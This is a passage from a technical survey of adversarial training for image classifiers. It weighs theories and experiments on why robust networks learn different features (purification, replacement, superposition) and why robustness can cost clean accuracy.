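*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* extends the argument to a small transformer trained on correctly labelled images with separate signal and noise patches. At small radii, attention learns to pick out the signal much as in clean training, and the network is robust on new images if N·SNR² is above a constant. At larger radii, up to some fraction of the signal's length, the attack prevents attention from learning, so all patches keep almost equal weight and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but needs a larger N·SNR² and more training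 steps. The main experiments used a radius of 5% of the signal's length, so they mostly tested the small-radius case.

Overfitting that is harmless on clean images can still be harmful under attack. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study ordinary linear regression in a setting where overfitting barely affects clean error. They prove that the fitted model is always vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even when the true relationship is robust.

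Adversarial training can also make overfitting worse when the features don't change. *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) analyses models whose features are fixed in advance, as in lazy training. In the cases it examines, adversarial training without a penalty on complex functions gave a larger error on new data than ordinary regression, but with a suitable penalty it gave a smaller one. This is consistent with the benefit of early stopping, which also limits the complexity of the functions the network can fit. In Rice and colleagues' experiments on deep networks, however, explicit penalties on the weights did no better than early stopping.

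### Why the theorems disagree

The theorems reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different radii and different training images.

| Result | Perturbation radius | Training images | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li, strong and weak features | Far below the strong feature's length | Very many, all with a strong feature | Near zero |
| Li and Li, three stages | Almost the signal's length | Signal longer than noise | At least about one half |
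| Lee and Chung | Above the size of noise entries, below the signal | A few unlearnable images | At least about one half |
| Chen and colleagues | Negligible next to the signal as d grows | Few compared with dimensions, some labels wrong | Near the share of wrong labels |
| Wang and colleagues | A small fraction of the signal's length | Few compared with dimensions, some labels wrong | Near the share of wrong labels |
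| *Vision Transformers* | A fraction of the signal's length | N·SNR² above a constant | Near zero |

The attack radius explains most of the difference between Li and Li's two theorems. In their theorem on strong and weak features, an attack leaves most of the strong feature in place, so the network can still learn it from attacked images, whereas in the three-stage theorem an attack removes nearly all of the signal.

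Comparing how fast the network learns signal and noise gives a rough idea of how sharply an attack can change what it learns. If a network trains only on attacked images and q = 3, an attack that removes a share s of the signal multiplies N·SNR³ by (1 − s)³. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, N·SNR³ falls from 8 to 1 if the attack removes half the signal, and to 0.008 if it removes 90%.

The radius also needs to be compared with the size of the noise. Wang and colleagues' networks memorise the noise in mislabelled images, and Lee and Chung's student memorises the noise in unlearnable ones, but only the student loses its robustness. In Wang and colleagues' setting, a perturbation is much shorter than a typical noise vector, so an adversary can reproduce only a weak copy of a memorised pattern. In Lee and Chung's setting, the adversary can change every number by more than σ, so the perturbation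 can be longer than the noise patch.

Real images are hard to place in this table. The relevant ratio is between the radius and the length of the signal that a network can use, and it probably varies between images and between architectures. Li and Li cite evidence that standard radii are much smaller than the distance between images of different classes, which seems to favour the optimistic theorems. But two photographs can differ mostly in their backgrounds, so the distance between them may be much larger than the usable signal.

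Wang and colleagues point to experiments in which adversarial training with a small radius did not overfit, as their theorem would suggest. Rice and colleagues' l2 results on the three smaller datasets fit this too, because the l2 radius allows a shorter perturbation than the l-infinity radius and robust accuracy fell less from its peak. On ImageNet, however, it fell more under l2 attacks than under l-infinity attacks, so radius alone cannot explain how much a network overfits.

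## What measurements of trained networks say about feature change

Theorists developed these accounts using small networks and artificial data, where they could choose the features. Nobody knows in advance which features a photograph contains, so experimenters have to infer them from trained networks. Allen-Zhu and Li did this by comparing filters before and after adversarial training. Others have built new training sets from a network's features, or counted the features in networks trained with and without adversarial training.

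### Training sets built from a network's features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that clean-trained networks are fragile because they use patterns that really do predict the class. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation. Clean training selects features only for usefulness, so it does not favour robust ones.

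To test this, they made a "robust" version of CIFAR-10, using the kind of feature matching that Li and Li later used. For each training image, they picked another at random, regardless of class, and adjusted its pixels until its representation in a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l2 radius of 0.5 nearly matched the first image's. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label.

Because the starting image is random, patterns the network doesn't use should have no relation to the label. Ilyas and colleagues used a clean-trained network to make a "non-robust" version in the same way. They trained new networks on each version, without attacks, and tested them on the original test images.

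| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, clean training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust version, clean training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust version, clean training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Clean training on the robust version produced some robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. This is modest evidence for replacement over purification. In the patch model, the robust version would keep the strong features but break the link between weak features and labels, so clean training would learn the strong ones. In the sparse coding model, a purified network uses the same features as a clean-trained one. Clean training on images built from those features should therefore form dense mixtures again, and the new network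 should be as fragile as one trained on the original images.

A second experiment used images that look mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image by at most 0.5 so that a clean-trained network assigned it to a target class, then labelled it with that class. They chose the target at random for one set, and for the other they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer".

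Networks trained on the random set correctly classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images, and those trained on the next-class set classified 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. A network that had learned only the visible content of the next-class images would misclassify every test image, labeling cats as deer, for example. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in ordinary images.

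This is evidence against memorised noise as the main cause of fragility in clean-trained networks, because a new network couldn't learn anything about other images from a perturbation based on one image's noise. But it doesn't distinguish between the other explanations (weak features, dense mixtures and averaged class centres), because each gives an adversary a direction that predicts the class on clean images.

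The lower score on the next-class set is evidence against the strongest form of replacement. According to Li and Li's theorem, clean training hardly learns strong features, so misleading visible content should barely affect accuracy. But in the experiment, test accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower when the visible content pointed to the wrong class than when it was uninformative.

Ilyas and colleagues also discuss two challenges to their argument. Gabriel Goh found that some information from robust features leaks into the random set, but it accounts for only a small part of test accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragility can have other causes, but argue that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks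 fragile unless training discourages networks from using them.

### Whether non-robust features help other learning methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a pattern can predict labels without capturing anything about the objects. For example, a network will learn a mark stamped on every cat in its training set. They proposed that a real feature should also help networks trained in other ways.

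They compared ordinary supervised learning with three methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. After training with each method, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images.

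On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust images and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for the non-robust images fell from 0.65 with supervised learning to 0.07 with contrastive learning, while the ratio for the robust images fell only from 0.88 to 0.78. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of task.

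The low ratios have another possible explanation. A non-robust image looks like its random starting image, and only a faint pattern in it matches the label. Without labels, little in training favours that pattern over the much stronger visible content. Contrastive learning also crops images and changes their colours during training, which may destroy faint patterns. The experiment therefore shows that these patterns are hard to learn without labels, but they could still be properties of the objects.

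The objection also does little to settle the dispute over purification and replacement. In supervised training, Li and Li's weak features only have to predict the class, and a dense mixture forms because its components correlate with the labels. Either the weak features or the mixture could fail to help a network that trains without labels.

Li and colleagues' second criticism is more damaging to the evidence for replacement. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 trained on robust images had about 19% robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. Without the usual random flips and crops during training, accuracy fell to 8% and 4%. In a separate comparison at 4/255, using robust images made from a different network, robust accuracy was only 3.5% with supervised learning and 0.2% with contrastive learning. Choosing the training images can therefore produce a little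 robustness, but how much depends heavily on how the network is trained.

### Superposition as a source of fragility

In superposition, features overlap because they outnumber the network's dimensions. Suppose a layer stores feature i as a direction vᵢ of length 1, and an input contains an amount aᵢ of each feature. The layer's output is h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, and reading off feature j gives

⟨vⱼ, h⟩ = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩.

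The second term, interference, is usually small because most features are absent from any one input, but an adversary can add a small amount of many features at once.

Suppose 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared inner products of one target feature with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. If an adversary changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, a perturbation of length 1 changes the target's reading by √5, or about 2.2. Without overlap, the largest change would be 1. The squared error can therefore grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

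*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported this relationship in small networks that compress and reconstruct artificial features. Their vulnerability to adversarial perturbations rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The perturbations were limited to a tenth of the average input's length, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

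In both superposition and dense mixtures, a neuron or direction responds slightly to many unrelated features. Superposition occurs because the network lacks room for every feature, so the overlap disappears completely only if the network drops some of them. Dense mixtures can form even when there is enough room.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature appeared. Rarer features led to more superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, where each feature overlaps with only one other.

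Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same feature frequency, these networks represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the clean-trained network. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of features probably matters too. The remaining features were arranged similarly to those in clean-trained networks, so adversarial training seems closer to removing some features than to replacing the whole set.

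For real images, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, either on clean images or adversarially with l2 radii of 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's outputs as a sum of a few directions from a long list. With 8, 16 or 32 directions allowed at a time, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately.

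Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But dropping weak features would also simplify a network's outputs, even if those features had never overlapped. Purification could do the same by removing the small contributions that dense mixtures make to each neuron's output. The result therefore fits cleaning, dropping and replacement. There is some doubt about which network they measured, because the layer widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.

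In the last stage of the network, clean images activated about 126 of the autoencoders' learned directions on average, and images attacked with PGD activated about 351. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that attacks on clean-trained networks combine very many features. However, an autoencoder may use more directions for any unfamiliar input, and Gorton and Lewis did not report a comparison with random perturbations of the same size.

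### Attacks that follow the overlap between classes

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied overlap between classes, whose directions can be read from a network's final layer. In the paper's artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to compress the evidence for k classes into m dimensions.

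When m equalled k, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer. Attacks succeeded when m was smaller than k. This is strong evidence that superposition can cause fragility by itself.

For a network with encoder W, the most efficient attack from class j to class k points along Wᵀ(w_k − w_j), where w_j and w_k are the class directions in the final layer. PGD found perturbations in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is weaker evidence than the failed attacks, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network that direction is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

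Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks learned different arrangements of the classes, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classifier. They measured how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and target classes, and compared these changes with the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Clean accuracy was 59% with two dimensions and 89% with ten. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight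 decay also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, as it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

Overlap between classes therefore affects attacks most when a network has very little room. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have enough room for ten classes and are still fragile, so their fragility must come mainly from something else, perhaps overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for fragility. They leave the effect of adversarial training on feature arrangements to future work, so their results favour neither purification nor replacement.

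### Feature counts before and after adversarial training

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training does not reduce superposition in every network. If superposition were the main cause of fragility, adversarial training should reduce it in all of them.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer uses the learned directions. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total activation over many images, the number of effective features is

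F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one direction has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

The researchers trained networks against PGD attacks of several strengths, and varied both the size of the network and the difficulty of the task.

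| Network and task | Change in effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes | Rise, up to twice the original number |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | Fall of up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 neurons or filters, MNIST | Fall, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 neurons or 64 filters, MNIST | Rise, even with ten classes |
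| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fall of up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rise, up to four times the original number |

When Bereska and colleagues made the ResNet-18 a quarter as wide, the rise in feature count in its deep layers disappeared. They conclude that networks with spare capacity gain features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it lose features. This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found less superposition in robust ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, which is a much harder task for a network of that size. The pattern did not always hold. On three-class tasks, weak adversarial training raised the count and strong adversarial training lowered it, and Bereska and colleagues could not explain why.

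The decreases in feature count fit replacement better than purification, because replacing many weak features with a few strong ones should lower the count, while purification keeps the same main features. The increases fit neither account well. They are closer to feature averaging, in which adversarial training splits combined features into separate ones, although the theory of averaging does not predict that the effect depends on width.

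F can also change without features appearing or vanishing. In the example with four directions, F would rise from 1.2 to 4 if the network started using its existing features equally. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their counts whether a network builds variants of its old features or replaces them. They suggest matching features between the clean-trained and adversarially trained networks by training a single autoencoder on both.

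In toy networks, researchers can identify which features disappear. In Elimadi's experiment with planted features, the weak ones disappeared. In an earlier part of the same work, adversarial training dropped more features than clean training did even though all 100 had the same strength, so weakness can't explain which ones it dropped. Elimadi found that the dropped features tended to interfere more with other features, although the printed formula for interference compares the 20 hidden dimensions instead of the 100 features.

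### Neurons with one main job

The case for superposition began with neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread this evidence. They found many of these neurons in InceptionV1, an image network with design problems that make its late layers hard to interpret. Cammarata reports that with later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, people can easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer.

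Other work extends the claim to language models. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

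These findings are compatible with dense mixtures. In the sparse coding model, every neuron that learns a feature responds mainly to that feature after clean training. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the mixture made up only about 7% of the filter's squared length and hardly affected the neuron's response to clean images. Someone studying the neuron on ordinary images would see it respond clearly to one feature, but an adversary could still exploit the mixture.

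Tests that switch off weakly active neurons would also miss the mixtures, because dense mixtures are part of the weights of the strongly active neurons, which these tests leave unchanged. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each token, and the language model's loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

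The findings are harder to reconcile with superposition, at least if it means that neurons combine unrelated features arbitrarily. But neurons that don't mix features this way can still interfere with one another when they connect through a layer with fewer dimensions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even a perfect list of features would not remove this interference, because a model has to write and read them all through the same small space. They describe the resulting connections between unrelated features as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

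Cammarata's result for image networks mildly favours purification over replacement, because neurons should be hard to interpret if clean training mostly learned weak patterns that look like noise. But a neuron that seems to detect cat faces may respond to a faint texture that usually accompanies them, and studying it on ordinary photographs might not reveal the difference. Researchers could check by attacking the image and measuring how much of the change in each neuron's input comes from its main feature. If purification is right, most of the change should come from many other features, each contributing a tiny amount.

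## Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

A network's clean accuracy is never below its robust accuracy, so a theorem that proves robust error goes to zero also proves that clean error does. The theorems on purification and on strong and weak features both prove this, so they imply that a network can become robust without losing clean accuracy. But in Li and Li's own CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 9 points, and Bunzel found a substantial loss even between networks with the same architecture. The theorems must leave out whatever causes this loss. Researchers have suggested that the cause could be class features that sometimes indicate the wrong class, too little training data, noisy labels or the training objective.

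### A strong feature that sometimes misleads

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input contains:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each a Gaussian number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

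Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary with an l-infinity radius of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature that far towards the wrong class. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, while the strong feature hardly changes.

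This attack leads to a limit on every classifier, linear or not. Say that an input's weak features indicate the class whose distribution they match. The strong feature either agrees or conflicts with them. Suppose a classifier goes against the weak features on a fraction *a* of the inputs where the two agree and a fraction *b* of those where they conflict.

On clean data, the weak features always point to the true class, so going against them is an error. The strong feature agrees with them in a share p of inputs, which gives

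clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong class, and the classifier is right only when it goes against them. Inputs with a correct strong feature are now the conflicting ones, so

robust accuracy ≤ (1 − p)·a + p·b.

Each term on the right is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching term in the clean error, because p is at least ½. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p = 0.95.

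| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked data. To do better on clean data, a classifier must follow the weak features on some inputs where they conflict with the strong one. But attacked inputs can show the same conflict, and conflicts caused by an attack are 19 times as common as natural ones.

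More data does not help, because the bound holds even when the distribution is known exactly. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, with slightly stronger weak features, a linear classifier trained on clean data has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives a classifier whose clean and robust accuracy are both p.

Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens showed a similar pattern. Clean training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Clean training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This is good evidence for the mechanism in linear classifiers, where each pixel is a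 feature, but weaker evidence for it in deep networks.

Li and Li's patch model has nearly the same setup, except that every image contains the strong feature of its own class. This corresponds to p = 1, where the bound imposes no limit, so a network can give up the weak features without losing clean accuracy.

The tradeoff depends on whether the strong feature is wrong or merely missing. If 5% of images had no strong feature, a classifier could use strong features where they exist and weak ones elsewhere, giving it almost 100% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. However, adversarial training might not find this classifier, because the filters can learn little from weak features that the attack erases.

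The more recent *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data and no misleading features, except in a special case where there is no loss. For Gaussian clusters in general, the classifier with the best clean accuracy gives extra weight to directions with little noise, even if the classes differ only slightly along them. An adversary can cancel such small differences, so a robust classifier has to rely on them less.

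### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that accuracy and robustness must conflict for images, because human vision is accurate and people cannot see the perturbations. They showed that even when a classifier can be both accurate and robust, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy if training data are limited.

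In linear regression with exact labels and more weights than training examples, many weight vectors fit the data, and training finds the one with the smallest norm. Adversarial training adds perturbed examples, which can reduce clean accuracy even though their labels are correct.

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1) with label 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1), so the model misses x₁. If we add the perturbed example (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1, the shortest vector that fits both is (½, ½, 1). The model now has half of the correct weight on x₁, but it also puts a weight of ½ on x₂, which has no effect on the true label.

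The result depends on how much each input number varies. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the average squared error on clean inputs rises from 1 to 2.75. Raghunathan and colleagues give a general formula for the improvement in clean error,

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv,

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, v is the change in the weights caused by the extra examples, and w is the part of the true weights that the model still lacks. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example they are 2.75 and −4.5, which add up to −1.75. Extra examples do no harm if all directions vary equally, or if there are enough of them to determine every weight.

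If limited data cause the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows, and on CIFAR-10 it did. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues. They found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added more. Both trends may be real, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical example in which, for small perturbations, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

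The finite-data account also suggests a remedy, called robust self-training:

1. Train a model on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new model on both sets with adversarial training.

The second model then has to be robust and agree with the first on typical inputs. In the regression example, this replaces the preference for short weight vectors with a penalty on changes that affect clean predictions. Among the weights that fit both examples, the penalty selects about (0.91, 0.09, 1), which reduces the clean error to 0.09. For linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the second model's clean error never exceeds the first's, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

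They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Clean training plus unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Without the unlabelled images, the robust network's clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower than a clean-trained network's. When both networks had those images, the gap was 4.6 points. Lack of data therefore seems to explain a good part of the loss. The rest could come from features that no robust network can use, or from needing still more images.

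### Noise in the labels

The theorems on purification and on strong and weak features also assume correct labels. Hao and Zhang's result on linear regression suggests that this assumption matters, because fitting noisy labels makes a linear model's weight vector long. An l2 perturbation of length α can change the model's prediction by α times the length of that vector, so a long vector makes the model fragile.

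For example, suppose each input includes 10,000 unimportant numbers with a standard deviation of 0.001. Together they form a vector of length about 0.1, nearly perpendicular to the corresponding vector in any other input. If a training label is off by 1, the model can fit the error by adding a weight vector of length 10 in the direction of that example's unimportant numbers. With 100 such labels, the added weights have a combined length of about 100. They typically change the prediction on a new input by only 0.1, so the overfitting looks harmless. But a perturbation of length 0.01 can change the prediction by 1.

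In Hao and Zhang's setting, clean error approaches zero as the training set grows, while error under attack grows without limit. Without label noise, the fitted weight vector is never longer than the true one, and the model stays robust.

Hao and Zhang regard ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors, as a variant of adversarial training in this setting. They prove that no penalty strength solves the problem. Either error under attack still grows without limit, or clean error becomes many times larger than without the penalty. Because that increase is relative, clean error may still approach zero, but more slowly.

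The proof requires the input variances and the true weights to decline slowly from one direction to the next. If either declines quickly, a model can be both accurate and robust using only the few most important directions, provided someone knows how many to keep. Hao and Zhang extend the result for training without a penalty to wide networks in the lazy regime, but not the result on penalties. The features are fixed in both cases, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from fitting noise, not from a change in what the network learns to detect.

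### The training objective

Ordinary adversarial training uses only attacked images, so it does not reward clean accuracy directly. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from splitting robust error into clean error and boundary error, gives each part its own term:

average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where x′ ranges over the allowed perturbations of x. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. The number 1/λ sets the balance.

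Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of length ε whose classes alternate, so every input lies within ε of the other class. The best clean classifier labels every clean input correctly but fails on all of them under attack. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. As 1/λ grows, training moves from the first classifier towards the second.

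In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the same setting moved accuracy smoothly from one goal to the other.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As 1/λ rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range. Mixing clean images into ordinary adversarial training involves a similar trade-off. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, using half clean and half attacked images raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% and lowered robust accuracy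 from 41.9% to 37.6%.

These results show that the training objective affects the balance a network strikes between clean and robust accuracy, but not that the two must conflict. Other changes can improve both. When Raghunathan and colleagues added unlabelled images to TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also aims to raise both, citing theoretical work that casts doubt on whether the trade-off is inherent.

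### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robustness does not inherently reduce clean accuracy on standard image datasets. If two images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, an adversary cannot make them identical. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

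| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual radius | Smaller distance divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

All the distances are more than twice the radius, although for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes) this is true only after removing a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

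They then prove that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can pick the class of the possible image nearest to the input. An unperturbed image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A perturbation shorter than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still picks the correct class.

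The measurements are evidence against explanations that require benchmark images of different classes to be nearly identical, as in the example with alternating intervals. Yang and colleagues also apply them to Tsipras and colleagues' example, in which the classes overlap because Gaussian values are unbounded. Their argument is weaker here because a sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap.

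Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from that distribution, with 3,072 weak features and η = 0.054. The l-infinity distance between two examples is the largest of more than 3,000 random differences, so it is rarely small. By a rough calculation, the closest pair from opposite classes would be almost 4 apart, about 35 times the radius at which the bound applies. The data would easily pass the separation test, but no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution.

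Human vision is probably better evidence that a suitable classifier exists, though this is disputable because people make more errors than networks on some benchmarks. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may do better there by using fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that a network can depend on such patterns even where a perfect robust classifier exists, and will then lose accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them.

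A robust and accurate classifier can also exist but be too complicated for a given network. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) contrasts the idea of an intrinsic tradeoff with Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple. The paper gives guarantees about the geometry of adversarially trained classifiers for any norm, including some for finite training sets. Raghunathan and colleagues object to Nakkiran's explanation because deep networks can fit even random labels. But Lee and Chung found that larger networks fail on far fewer CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that size matters for learning robust features, as opposed to memorising.

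In experiments by Yang and colleagues, clean accuracy fell mostly on new images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES at 1/λ = 3 correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 94% of attacked ones, so the two terms of the objective hardly conflicted on the training set. On the test set, it correctly classified 85.6% of clean images and 46.6% of attacked ones. A network trained only on clean images scored 93.8% on clean test images.

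One attempt to narrow this gap used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by only 0.9 points and robust accuracy by only 2.4, and the TRADES network was still more than 7 points less accurate on clean images than a clean-trained network with dropout.

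## How large the trade-off is in measured models

On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of robust networks is on average about 8 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel calculated this average from published results at the usual l-infinity radius and made the same comparison on three other benchmarks. The best recent networks lose much less, mainly because researchers now train larger networks on millions of generated images.

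### Robust networks compared with ordinary ones

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust network's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy that ordinary training would have given. Bunzel looked up this missing figure in earlier papers and public model collections for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks.

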